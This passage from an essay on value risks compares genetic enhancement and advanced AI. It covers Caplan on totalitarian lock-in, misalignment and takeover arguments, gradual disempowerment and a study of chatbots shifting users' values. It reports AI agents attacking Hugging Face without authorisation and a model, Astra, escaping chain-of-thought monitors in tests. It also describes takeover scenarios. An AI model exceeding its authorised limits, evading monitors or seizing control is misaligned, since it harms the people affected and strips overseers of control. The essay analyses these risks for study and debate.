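The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a similar difficulty for individuals in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines a woman who has a single chance to become a vampire. All of the woman's friends have already become vampires and say that they love their new lives, but they cannot explain those lives to anyone who isn't a vampire. The woman can't imagine what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what she wants. Her present dislike of drinking blood seems a poor guide to how much she would enjoy being a vampire, because the dislike would disappear, but her later enthusiasm would itself be a result of the change.

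Paul thinks many real decisions are like this, including whether to have a first child. She suggests that people can choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be like.

This is sensible advice for an adult considering a drug that might change her character. It doesn't help much with heritable editing, because parents would make the choice for their child. Nora, the girl whose parents might have given her an overwhelming desire to make music, would never discover what it was like to acquire that desire, because she would always have had it. Huxley's citizens are in the same position, since the state begins to condition them before birth. Unlike a convert, they have no earlier life to compare with their present one.

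### Three standards for judging a change

People who want to call a change of values better or worse can use one of three standards:

- **Endorsement before and after.** The change is acceptable if people would agree to it beforehand and are glad of it afterwards.
- **Reflection free of manipulation.** The change is acceptable if people would approve of it after learning the facts, meeting others who live differently and thinking it over, with nobody steering them.
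- **An objective account of the good.** The change is acceptable if it brings people more of what is good for them, such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not they want it.

The standards agree about some cases and disagree about others.

| Change | Endorsement | Reflection | Objective good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug cures a willing patient's depression | Better | Better | Better |
| Evidence and argument turn slaveholders against slavery | Not acceptable, if they would have refused beforehand | Better | Better |
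| Huxley's state conditions its citizens | Not acceptable to earlier generations | Probably worse | Worse |
| An edit leaves people with little interest in friendship, and they still approve after careful thought | Depends on whether their parents' generation agrees | Acceptable | Worse, if friendship is good in itself |

Requiring people to endorse a change both before and after it happens blocks the simplest trick, in which a state changes people and then cites their gratitude. But the requirement gives those who hold the old values a veto, and many moral improvements would have failed if everyone had needed to agree beforehand. It is also hard to apply to heritable edits, because the child does not exist before the edit and someone from an earlier generation has to answer on her behalf.

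Reflection deals better with both problems. In Huxley's novel, the ruler Mustapha Mond keeps Shakespeare and the Bible locked away and sends people who think too independently to remote islands. He would hardly need these precautions if he thought everyone would still support the system after hearing the alternatives. Helmholtz Watson, one of the most gifted citizens, has already begun to feel that the slogans he writes for a living are empty.

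Deciding what counts as manipulation is difficult, since every parent shapes a child's values. One workable rule is that an influence is manipulative if it succeeds by making people less able to question it. Under this rule, a kind upbringing isn't manipulative, and an edit that made people slightly more patient might not be either, but an edit that prevented doubt would be. The rule doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Two groups with different inherited desires could both reflect carefully and reach different conclusions, and both conclusions would be acceptable under the rule.

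An objective account can settle such disagreements, and it gives the clearest answer about the gentler Brave New World. If truth and lasting love are good for people, then the citizens' lives are missing something, however satisfied they are. But it is hard to know what belongs on the list of goods, and whoever writes it could easily include just the things they happen to like. Rowland's results give some support for including contact with reality, but widespread agreement is not proof, and past majorities have agreed on terrible things.

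Reflection is the most useful of the three in practice, because people can start using it before they agree on what is good. They can also check whether its conditions hold, such as whether citizens can read banned books or leave the country. An objective list is still useful as a warning. If people lose something that nearly every past society prized, such as friendship, it is worth finding out why before accepting that they are content without it.

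### Would reflection correct the worst values?

Relying on reflection assumes that people with bad values would tend to improve them if they thought hard enough. David Althaus doubts this in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. He worries most about malevolent personality traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, and about ideological fanaticism of the kind found in Nazism, Stalinism and some religious movements.

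Fanatical ideologies typically forbid questioning and treat anyone who disagrees as evil, so a fanatic may refuse to reflect at all. A sadist may reflect and still see nothing wrong with cruelty. Althaus notes that some people with malevolent traits dislike their urges and would get rid of them if they could, but others approve of theirs and regard empathy as a weakness.

He thinks these values are more dangerous than ordinary selfishness, because fanatics and sadists may want other people to suffer. Altruists could bargain with selfish people, who don't care about suffering and might agree to prevent it in exchange for something else. Bargaining would be much harder with someone who considered suffering good. With powerful enough technology, such people could make the future far worse than an empty one.

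Althaus's doubt is more serious for sadists than for fanatics. Some fanatics change their minds when they leave a closed group and meet the people they were taught to hate, and a fair process of reflection should include such experiences. But a sadist might know every relevant fact and still not want to change. Supporters of reflection must then either accept the sadist's conclusion or require that people care about others before their reflections count. This requirement is reasonable, but it means accepting at least one objective claim about what is good.

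The damage such people can do also depends on how much power they have. A few sadists would have little influence on a society whose members reflected together and voted, but a sadist in charge of a world state would not need anyone else to agree.

### Could a state make its people's approval permanent?

Caplan, the economist worried about a totalitarian world state, thinks that biotechnology could help a dictatorship last. In *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 chapter, he estimates that the brutal governments of the 20th century killed more than 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and that the main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. That largely failed, and later leaders often abandoned the attempt. Stalin's and Mao's successors, for example, relaxed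 the terror. In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan argues that how long such a regime survives depends mainly on succession, because a sceptic can hide his doubts until he reaches the top.

Genetics could make it harder for a secret sceptic to take power. In a passage from the chapter that he quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan starts from the claim that genes significantly influence political orientation. A moderately ambitious regime could test people's DNA and keep those inclined towards critical thinking and individualism out of the ruling party. A more ambitious one could kill or sterilise them, or use selective abortion. The most advanced could take over reproduction entirely, breeding loyal citizens in test tubes and raising them in state orphanages. Caplan thinks the chance of a secret sceptic taking power would soon become extremely small.

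Testing party members would be much easier than redesigning a whole population, but it would still require accurate genetic scores. Suppose a score for scepticism explains 4% of the variation in that trait, and the party excludes the half of the population with the highest scores. About 29% of the most sceptical 1% of people would still be eligible. If the score explained 50% of the variation, only about 0.5% of that group would be. Current genetic scores for personality are far closer to the 4% score, so a dictator today would do better to rely on informers.

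Caplan does not object to parents editing their children. Parents want different things, so he expects their choices to produce healthier and cleverer people who are as varied as people are now. He worries more about governments, which might start by screening out violent temperaments and end by screening for conformity. The economist Dan Klein trusts parents less and fears that designer babies would have a shallower moral life. In *Designer Babies Are Nothing to Fear*, Caplan replies that parents try hard to teach kindness and would hardly select against sympathy. He is right about deliberate choices, but parents competing for places at a good school could still weaken their children's sympathy by accident.

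Klein also thinks that governments would get involved in designing babies, as they did in schooling. Caplan answers that people in Western societies now regard government control over reproduction as totalitarian. This attitude offers some protection, but it is itself a value that could change, and American states were forcibly sterilising people well into the 20th century.

A regime that succeeded would cause both kinds of loss. Its first subjects would lose the power to change their society, and their descendants might lose the wish to change it. Reflection would then be useless as a safeguard, because the state would have removed the people most likely to question it. (AI could lock in a regime's values without changing anyone's genes.)

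In a passage that he also posted on Econlib (2008), Caplan asks how likely a totalitarian world government is to emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His chapter puts the chance at 5%. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, he would lower this to 3% with reproductive freedom for parents and raise it to 10% with extensive government regulation of the technology. The number of countries affects his estimate much more. He gives 0.1% if there are always at least as many independent countries as now, and 25% if only one is left. Caplan admits that this is guesswork, but he has good reason to put so much weight on the number of countries. A state that bred out its critics would probably also lose some of its best scientists and generals, which would be far more dangerous if it still had rivals.

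## Which dangers of advanced AI are value risks?

Most of the dangers that AI researchers discuss are capability risks, because they would kill people or take away their power. But some are value risks, because they would change what people care about while leaving them alive, healthy and free. AI could also make bad values last. For example, a dictatorship that bred out its critics might not need their talents if machines could do the work of its scientists and generals.

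| Danger | What happens to people | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI to build weapons or attack computer networks | They die or lose essential services | Capability |
| An AI system with the wrong goals takes control | They die or lose all power, and the future may go to worthless ends | Usually both |
| Economies, states and cultures gradually stop needing people | They may stay comfortable but lose influence | Capability, and often value |
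| Rulers use AI to make their regime permanent | They cannot change their society's direction | Capability, and value if the regime's values are bad |
| People let AI think for them and lose their skills | They become less able | Capability |
| AI advice shifts people's priorities | They can do as much as before but want different things | Value, if the new priorities are worse |
| AI makes human work seem worthless | Their income may fall, and others respect their skills less | Both |
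| Nobody needs anything people do (ikigai risk) | They are comfortable but have less purpose | Value |

### Powerful systems with the wrong goals

The fear that AI could end humanity usually rests on misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers meant it to pursue. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument step by step. In simpler words, it runs:

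1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
2. They might be unable to control it.
3. How intelligent a system is does not determine what goals it has (the "orthogonality thesis").
4. So people could build a system that they cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values.
5. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to pursue certain intermediate goals, some of them dangerous to people (the "instrumental convergence thesis").
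6. So people could build an AI system that threatens humanity's existence.

Self-improvement is an example of an intermediate goal. A system can do nearly any task better if it becomes more intelligent, so it has a reason to improve itself whatever its task is.

The argument needs great power and bad goals together. Someone can switch off a feeble program with terrible goals. A very powerful system that shared people's values might take many decisions out of their hands, but it would have no reason to kill them or waste their future. Roughly,

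P(disaster) = P(a system escapes control) × P(its goals are bad, given that it escapes)

Someone who estimated these two probabilities at, say, 20% and 50% would put the risk of disaster at 10%. Halving either probability halves the risk, so it makes sense both to keep systems under control and to give them better goals.

A weak AI system may later become dangerous. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) imagine one group running an AI system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishing an algorithm that provides it. The system finds the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, although neither group built a dangerous machine on its own. Critch and Krueger also argue that a system could be deadly without having hostile goals. People could not survive in most of the Earth's possible states, so a system powerful enough to transform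 the planet would probably make it unliveable unless someone had taken care to prevent this.

Vold and Harris's argument shows that such a system is possible, but they do not estimate how likely it is. They discuss doubts about how far a machine could improve itself. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for example, has speculated that problems become so much more complex at higher levels that every kind of intelligence eventually reaches a limit. But a system might gain a decisive advantage without a rapid cycle of self-improvement. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. The attack is evidence that AI systems can exceed the limits people set for them, but it is not evidence about whether AI would make life less meaningful.

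A takeover could cause both kinds of loss. In a well-known example of Bostrom's, a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone and turns the Earth and much of space into paperclips, so the future contains almost nothing of value. The two losses can also occur separately. If the machine killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with happy, curious minds, its victims would lose just as much, but the future would not be worthless. People would lose their power, but perhaps little else, if the machine kept them safe and managed their affairs wisely forever.

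The future could also be worse than worthless. Grey and Segerie describe "suffering risks", in which there is far more misery than in all of history so far. For instance, trillions of artificial minds might do computational work in terrible conditions. If those minds could suffer, this would be an enormous value risk even if every human stayed healthy and free.

### Losing power without a takeover

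People might also lose control without any machine seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through ordinary competition:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but they do not do so automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems need their labour and thought.
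3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to support themselves.

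In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Farmers, shippers and cafés provide coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because someone needs their work. If AI did that work, wages would no longer fund this spending. A company that kept its human workers because it was loyal to them would lose business to rivals that used AI.

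Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments also depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and that this dependence helped bring about public education and wider political rights. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters.

Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear because their communities fail or die out. But if AI systems could write, spread and refine an ideology, it might survive without healthy human followers, so it could do much more harm.

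Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through shares or government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. Most economic activity might eventually serve aims unrelated to them. The paper compares the cultural form of this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

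Critch and Krueger describe how this could even lead to extinction. Companies run entirely by AI could move into mining, oil and manufacturing until they were able to supply one another with everything they needed. People would then have nothing to offer them in trade, and the companies' pollution could make the planet uninhabitable.

Both forms are capability risks because people lose the power to steer their future, even if they live in luxury. They are also value risks if the world's resources go to pointless ends or if culture changes people for the worse.

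Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep doing so once they no longer needed their citizens. Norway offers some reassurance, since it stayed a democracy after oil gave it an income that did not depend on wages. But it is a weak test, because it still needs its people to run its hospitals, schools and army.

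*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while many jobs still needed people, people would keep some bargaining power. However, it might be hard to tell in time whether progress would stall. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers might therefore be doing better than ever shortly before they lost their influence.

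### Can AI advice change what people care about?

Asking a chatbot about a difficult decision may change a person's priorities as well as their knowledge of the facts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether this happens even when the chatbot recommends nothing.

Researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, a person had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked where they lived. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their own values. Nobody used AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, three groups of 50 talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and a fourth group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without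 promoting any value or settling the question.

Compared with the readers, all three chatbot groups moved towards personal values, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on an index built from six-point ratings, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 65th or 70th percentile. The shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma.

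The experiment is good evidence that a conversation can briefly shift people's priorities without any attempt to persuade them. How much participants liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities shifted, so they may be poor judges of its influence. But every dilemma set personal aims against social ones, and conversations about other subjects might shift priorities in a different direction. The experiment also involved only one conversation, so it does not show whether repeated shifts would add up to lasting value drift. Even if each shift faded, someone who consulted a chatbot before every important decision might make all of those decisions with shifted priorities.

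The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot told to change people's moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. They also cite research on people who wrote with a biased AI assistant. Most did not notice its influence on their attitudes, and warnings did not reduce that influence.

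A shift towards personal values can be good. A woman who always gives way to her family, for example, might do well to think more about her own career. The shift becomes a value risk if it leads people to neglect others whom they would still care about after careful reflection.

Heavy dependence on AI could also weaken people's abilities, which Critch and Krueger call "enfeeblement". They suggest tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills so that a widespread decline would be noticed. This is a sensible precaution against a capability risk, but it would not detect a change in values, such as people no longer caring about their neighbours while keeping all these abilities.

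### How could AI lock in one set of values?

Rulers could use AI to lock in their values on purpose. Even harsh governments have depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Machines that carried out every order would remove that check, and they could also watch the population far more closely than human informers can. Better alignment would not solve this problem, because a system that did exactly what its owner wanted would also obey a tyrant.

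Lock-in could also happen by accident if a few AI models influenced what most people read, wrote and believed. Rahman and colleagues cite many studies finding that the values in commercial models' answers are closest to those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. Text written by AI becomes training material for later models, which may repeat its assumptions. Grey and Segerie warn that entrenching present views in this way could stop moral progress.

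Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern passing from one model to another. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an emotionally volatile character called Sydney. The conversations spread online and entered the training data of later models. Users could then bring out similar behaviour in unrelated models with a few lines of text.

The same example shows why accidental lock-in may be easier to reverse than a dictatorship. AI companies disliked the Sydney pattern and now usually adjust their models to prevent it. They also replace models often, and customers can switch between them. Rahman and colleagues found that their participants moved in the same direction, but the participants' values and advice did not become detectably more alike. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. But companies will correct a model's values only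 if someone notices a problem and objects, and people who had come to share those values would have no reason to object.

### How do experts rank these dangers?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

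Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). More than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses counted as catastrophic. The five risks below had the highest average severity, assuming companies and governments took no extra precautions.

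| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Capability |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | A cause of other risks |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Capability |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | Mainly capability |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Mainly capability |

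The differences in severity are too small for the exact order to mean much. The probabilities are also likely too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters.

Several of the other categories come close to value risks. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers emotional dependence on AI and weaker social ties. "Loss of human agency" includes losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life. "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort" includes the possibility that people will appreciate human skill less when AI can produce endless art, music and writing. An illustrator might keep her ability and even her income but find that nobody cares any more whether a person drew the picture. People might also stop acquiring such skills.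 Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to invest less in training for work that AI may soon take over, even before AI can do it well.

Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, but eighth when Saeri and colleagues let all the experts choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have considered harms that the severity scale did not fully capture, or that some risks seemed more striking to people from other specialities.

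The scale left out most of what makes something a value risk. It listed ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial losses, civil rights and privacy, but had none for lost meaning, weaker relationships or worse values. An expert who thought AI would leave a billion people safe and free but without purpose had no obvious place to record that. The low ranking of overreliance is therefore weak evidence that value risks matter less. The study would need another area of harm for such losses to compare them fairly with other risks.

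### Why has AI safety research left some bad futures aside?

The ARCHES research agenda deliberately left out "suboptimal futures", in which people survive but flourish much less than they could. Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid a debate about what makes a future suboptimal, and they thought most readers would not expect to find such futures under the heading "existential". They called enfeeblement "a serious risk to the value of human society", but their agenda covered it mainly because weaker people might mismanage dangerous technology and die out.

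This was a reasonable way to limit a technical agenda. Engineers with very different moral views can agree that AI should not kill everyone, but they might never agree on what would make survival worthwhile. However, disagreement about how to describe a bad future doesn't make it less bad.

Some later work includes such futures. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter has a section on value lock-in, though it puts ikigai risk in an optional note. Krueger also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which covers futures in which people survive in comfort. The paper evaluates economies, states and cultures by how well they give people what they want, and leaves aside whether they are ethical or just. By this standard, a society that satisfied its members' shallow or cruel wishes would look successful. Neither work is a technical agenda like ARCHES, so technical researchers may still leave these futures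 out even though the wider literature on AI risk includes them.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think extinction already gets too much attention. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, compare the discussion to a Buddhist tale in which a hare is hit on the head by a falling fruit and starts a stampede by announcing that the world is ending. They argue that dramatic predictions draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now, especially to disadvantaged groups, and they quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's sarcastic question, "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" They also see a conflict of interest when leaders of AI companies, who profit from the technology, shape the debate about its ethics. And they object that the people who warn of extinction are mostly white, male and Western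 but claim to represent all of humanity.

The complaint about attention is fair wherever money or political effort moves from present victims to speculative dangers, but it does not show that the dangers are unreal. Company leaders can have selfish reasons both to exaggerate a risk, because it makes their products sound powerful, and to play it down, because regulation could cost them money. These motives are a good reason to seek independent evidence. Jecker and colleagues want people to take the risk of extinction seriously alongside other ethical problems.

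Critch and Krueger suggest that the two concerns often overlap. AI systems in 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity, but they already raised problems of safety, fairness and accountability. Solving those problems might help with more powerful systems, and a society that could not hold companies accountable for small harms would struggle to prevent large ones. The overlap is only partial, because some safety methods that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones.

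The criticism about who speaks for humanity is more serious for value risks than for extinction. People from almost any culture can agree that everyone dying would be a disaster, but they disagree much more about whether a shift towards personal ambition, or a life without necessary work, would make things worse. If a small group of Western researchers decided which values AI should protect, they could cause the kind of lock-in they were trying to prevent.

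## Are enhanced humans a safer route to greater intelligence than AI?

In December 2015, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla answered a question on Quora about Elon Musk's view that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat". Khosla called the concern valid but thought the danger was probably more manageable than Musk implied. He wrote that he could think of "more scary technologies" and named CRISPR. *Top VC Says Gene Editing Is Riskier Than Artificial Intelligence* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported his answer, though the headline slightly overstates it, because Khosla went on to say only that CRISPR had "equally scary potential". Chinese researchers were already trying CRISPR on human embryos, whereas he thought computers that could take over might be 20, 30 or 50 years away.

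Some of the people who worry most about AI now hope to use genetic engineering to produce people intelligent enough to work out how to make AI safe, or to persuade everyone else not to build it. Critics reply that these people might be no kinder than AI and would be harder to correct. The two sides disagree about whether enhanced humans or AI would be more likely to preserve what people value now.

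### How much cleverer, and by what method?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the basic case for human intelligence amplification (raising human intelligence well above its present range) in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think today's researchers can't solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, but that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might. They also consider humans "pre-aligned", since people share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning.

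Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts online as "tsvibt", works with the Berkeley Genomics Project, the nonprofit that, according to Undark, convened the 2025 Berkeley meeting on reproductive genetics. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets the more exact target of many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above average. That is nominally an IQ of 205, though the scale isn't meaningful that high, and about one person in a trillion would reach it by chance. He would stop there because going further would add needless risk.

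The enhancement method affects how much value drift to expect. Benson-Tilsen thinks the risk is highest with brain emulation, scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The regions beneath the cortex, which do much to shape what people care about, are especially hard to model. Engineers would fill the gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work, so the copy might think like a human but want something else.

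Adults could consent to being enhanced, and there would be no long wait for children to grow up. But Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain in intelligence from editing adult brain cells is only two or three standard deviations, because most of the brain's development is over. Electronic links between brain areas would probably need more than a million connections to help much. Current implants have fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

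He therefore prefers to start with embryos. If a genetic score explains one ninth of the differences in intelligence, raising the score by one standard deviation raises intelligence by a third of a standard deviation (√(1/9)). A score ten standard deviations above average would add about 50 IQ points. At that accuracy, his full target would need a score about 21 standard deviations above average, and no one with such a score exists to check the prediction against. Nobody yet knows, also, how to put such a heavily altered cell into the right chemical state to become a healthy baby.

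### Millidge's case against engineered humans

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He imagines production on an industrial scale. Laboratories would make eggs and sperm from other cells, choose among millions of embryos or edit them, and grow the chosen ones in artificial wombs. If each child cost $100,000, then $1 trillion, about the scale of spending on AI data centres, would pay for 10 million children a year. Society would soon depend on these people, so their goals would matter as much as an AI's. His argument runs roughly like this:

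1. People have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status, and some are very good at hiding their intentions.
2. Power and wealth tend to make them worse.
3. Engineers can detect and correct bad goals in a machine much more easily than in a person.
4. So if they cannot align AI, they have no hope of aligning engineered humans.

Most of his essay defends the third step. Developers choose what an AI learns from. They can record its internal workings without its noticing, pause it, restore an earlier version, and put copies of it through different experiments. Nobody can do any of this with a person. A child who recognises propaganda can learn the opposite lesson from it. A company also has to align only one set of weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), because every copy of the model is the same, whereas each engineered child would turn out differently.

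Genetic experiments would also be slow, since researchers would have to wait about 20 years to see how a child turned out. They could study existing people instead, but very few are at the extremes of intelligence, and none has an IQ of 300. Millidge thinks an IQ that high might be possible, but admits that this depends on genetic effects continuing to add up far outside the tested range.

Correcting a mistake would raise a worse problem. Millidge imagines that 10% of an enhanced generation turn out to be brilliant sociopaths planning to seize power, and asks whether society would execute them, imprison them for life or brainwash them. A company can delete a bad AI model. His example shows that some of the control he finds lacking over enhanced humans is control that nobody should have over a person.

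### Kh's reply

A writer who posts on the forum LessWrong as Kh answered Millidge in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. Kh would rather improve human abilities than build AI smarter than people, for at least the next 100 years. The reply lists the advantages of the human route without weighing them against those of AI. Its main argument is about similarity:

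1. A being's values depend fairly smoothly on how it is made.
2. People growing up in present societies have pretty good values.
3. So somewhat altered people growing up in somewhat altered societies would have pretty good values too.

Kh compares this to archery. People have drawn the target of "right values" around where their own arrows landed, so shooting similar arrows in a similar way is a decent strategy for hitting it again. Training a new kind of mind from scratch is like shooting a very different arrow.

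Change would also be slower, so parents, voters and officials would have years to think about each improvement, and they already know a great deal about raising and governing people. Power would stay more widely spread because enhanced children would grow up in different families, schools and countries. No company would own them, and no single laboratory would control the next advance.

Existing people would also remain useful for longer with human enhancement than with AI. Enhanced people would still be expensive to raise and would eat about as much as anyone else, so a person of average intelligence could probably find work for a long time, whereas AI systems might be cheap to copy by the million. Enhanced people would need the same air and water as everyone else, and the laws that protected their unenhanced parents from swindlers would also protect other unenhanced people, such as the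 Amish. If Kh is right, human enhancement would contribute much less than AI to gradual disempowerment.

Kh is less convincing about the worst case. If enhanced people formed their own state and killed everyone else, Kh says, it would be very bad, but "it would still be a human future". The victims would lose as much as the victims of any AI takeover. The difference matters only to someone who cares about humanity's future apart from how its members treat one another. (Kh accepts that both routes could be bad.)

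Kh and Millidge also imagine different programmes. Power probably does stay spread out if parents choose enhancement one child at a time, but a government or company that pays for 10 million children a year from artificial wombs will also decide who raises them and what they learn. Benson-Tilsen considers this danger in *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), where he discusses governments that select children for obedience or a willingness to be violent.

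### Does being similar mean having similar values?

Kh's argument from similarity is strongest for small changes. Many people already have IQs above 130, and they don't seem to want radically different things from everyone else.

Even at seven standard deviations, the genetic change might be smaller than it sounds. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that everyone has an even chance of getting the helpful version of each. The average person has 5,000 helpful versions, and the standard deviation is 50. Someone seven standard deviations above average has 5,350, and the rest of her DNA could be ordinary.

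But a small genetic change can have large effects once it takes the body outside its usual range. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of Robert Wadlow, who was nearly nine feet tall, had circulation problems and died at 22. (A hormonal disorder caused his height, so this is only an analogy.) The same could be true of minds. Kh's claim that values depend smoothly on how a being is made amounts to something like

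difference in values ≤ L × difference in constitution

where L measures how sensitive values are to physical changes. Nobody knows L. If it is large, even a modest change to the brain could produce someone who wants very different things.

Benson-Tilsen suggests that people might be kind only while they depend on one another, and that highly enhanced people might no longer depend on anyone else. Selecting for other traits could also reduce kindness or wisdom if the traits are genetically correlated, and people might not notice the loss if the genetic scores did not measure kindness or wisdom.

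Millidge points out that past societies held very different values from ours, though their members were biologically much like us, so similar biology does not guarantee shared values. He concludes that the moral values people most want AI to have come mainly from culture and language, and that AI can learn them from text. But an AI could know what people value without caring about it, like the clever sociopath in Millidge's own example, who knows the moral rules and exploits other people's trust in them. The moral knowledge of current AI models is therefore weak evidence of how they would use great power. Enhanced children would probably start with something closer to ordinary human feelings, which seem to be a large part of why most people care about others.

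Enhanced humans would also almost certainly be conscious. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, calls this a clear advantage, since AI might bring about the future Bostrom fears, in which there are no conscious beings. For anyone who thinks value requires experience, this is a strong reason to prefer human successors.

### Many different minds or one mind copied

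Human variety can provide protection, although Millidge counts it as a problem because each person would need aligning separately. Suppose each new mind has a 5% chance of having terrible values. If ten people share power and their chances are independent, the probability that six or more have terrible values is about three in a million. If ten copies of one AI share power, they all have the same values, so the probability that all ten are terrible is 5%.

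For this reason, a commenter on Kh's post would accept a programme in which 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, since the others could deal with them. At the scale Millidge imagines, that would mean 100,000 new psychopaths a year. Whether the majority could restrain them depends on how much damage one person can do. If any one of the ten people in the example could release a deadly pathogen, the relevant figure is the 40% chance that at least one of them is terrible.

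It is also doubtful that enhanced people would be independent of one another, because children selected using the same genetic score might share the same flaw. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community, repeat one another's mistakes and gain too much trust from everyone else. The commenter on Kh's post suggests editing different variants in different people so that they don't all share the same flaw.

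### Can people still read an AI's reasoning?

Part of Millidge's case is that people can watch an AI think. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can check it for signs of deception.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought became less dependable in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its Astra model, disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought, and it sometimes escaped the monitors in tests where OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI's tests also rated Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, which is reassuring, but such ratings are harder to trust when a model can conceal more. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of auditing a model that do not depend on its chain of thought.

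Fortune (2026) reported a related concern about Astra's "looped" design, which passes information through parts of the model repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the design until people could not follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

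Millidge had expected that AI might stop reasoning in words. He thinks researchers could still decode its internal signals, because the system has to pass information to itself in a usable form. Decoding techniques exist, but people may not be able to read that form easily or completely. The techniques would also have to keep improving as fast as the models do.

Millidge is still right that developers have more access to an AI's mind than anyone has to a person's, since nothing OpenAI disclosed makes people easier to inspect. But developers can restore an earlier version of an AI only once they know something is wrong, and restoring it does not undo what the system has already done. Millidge concedes that present control over AI is "likely far from sufficient".

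People have to judge one another by behaviour, but they have long practice at it and can watch a child grow up for 20 years. Still, voters and colleagues have often trusted charming, ruthless people, and someone far more intelligent than everyone around her might be much better at hiding what she wants.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Enhanced humans | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
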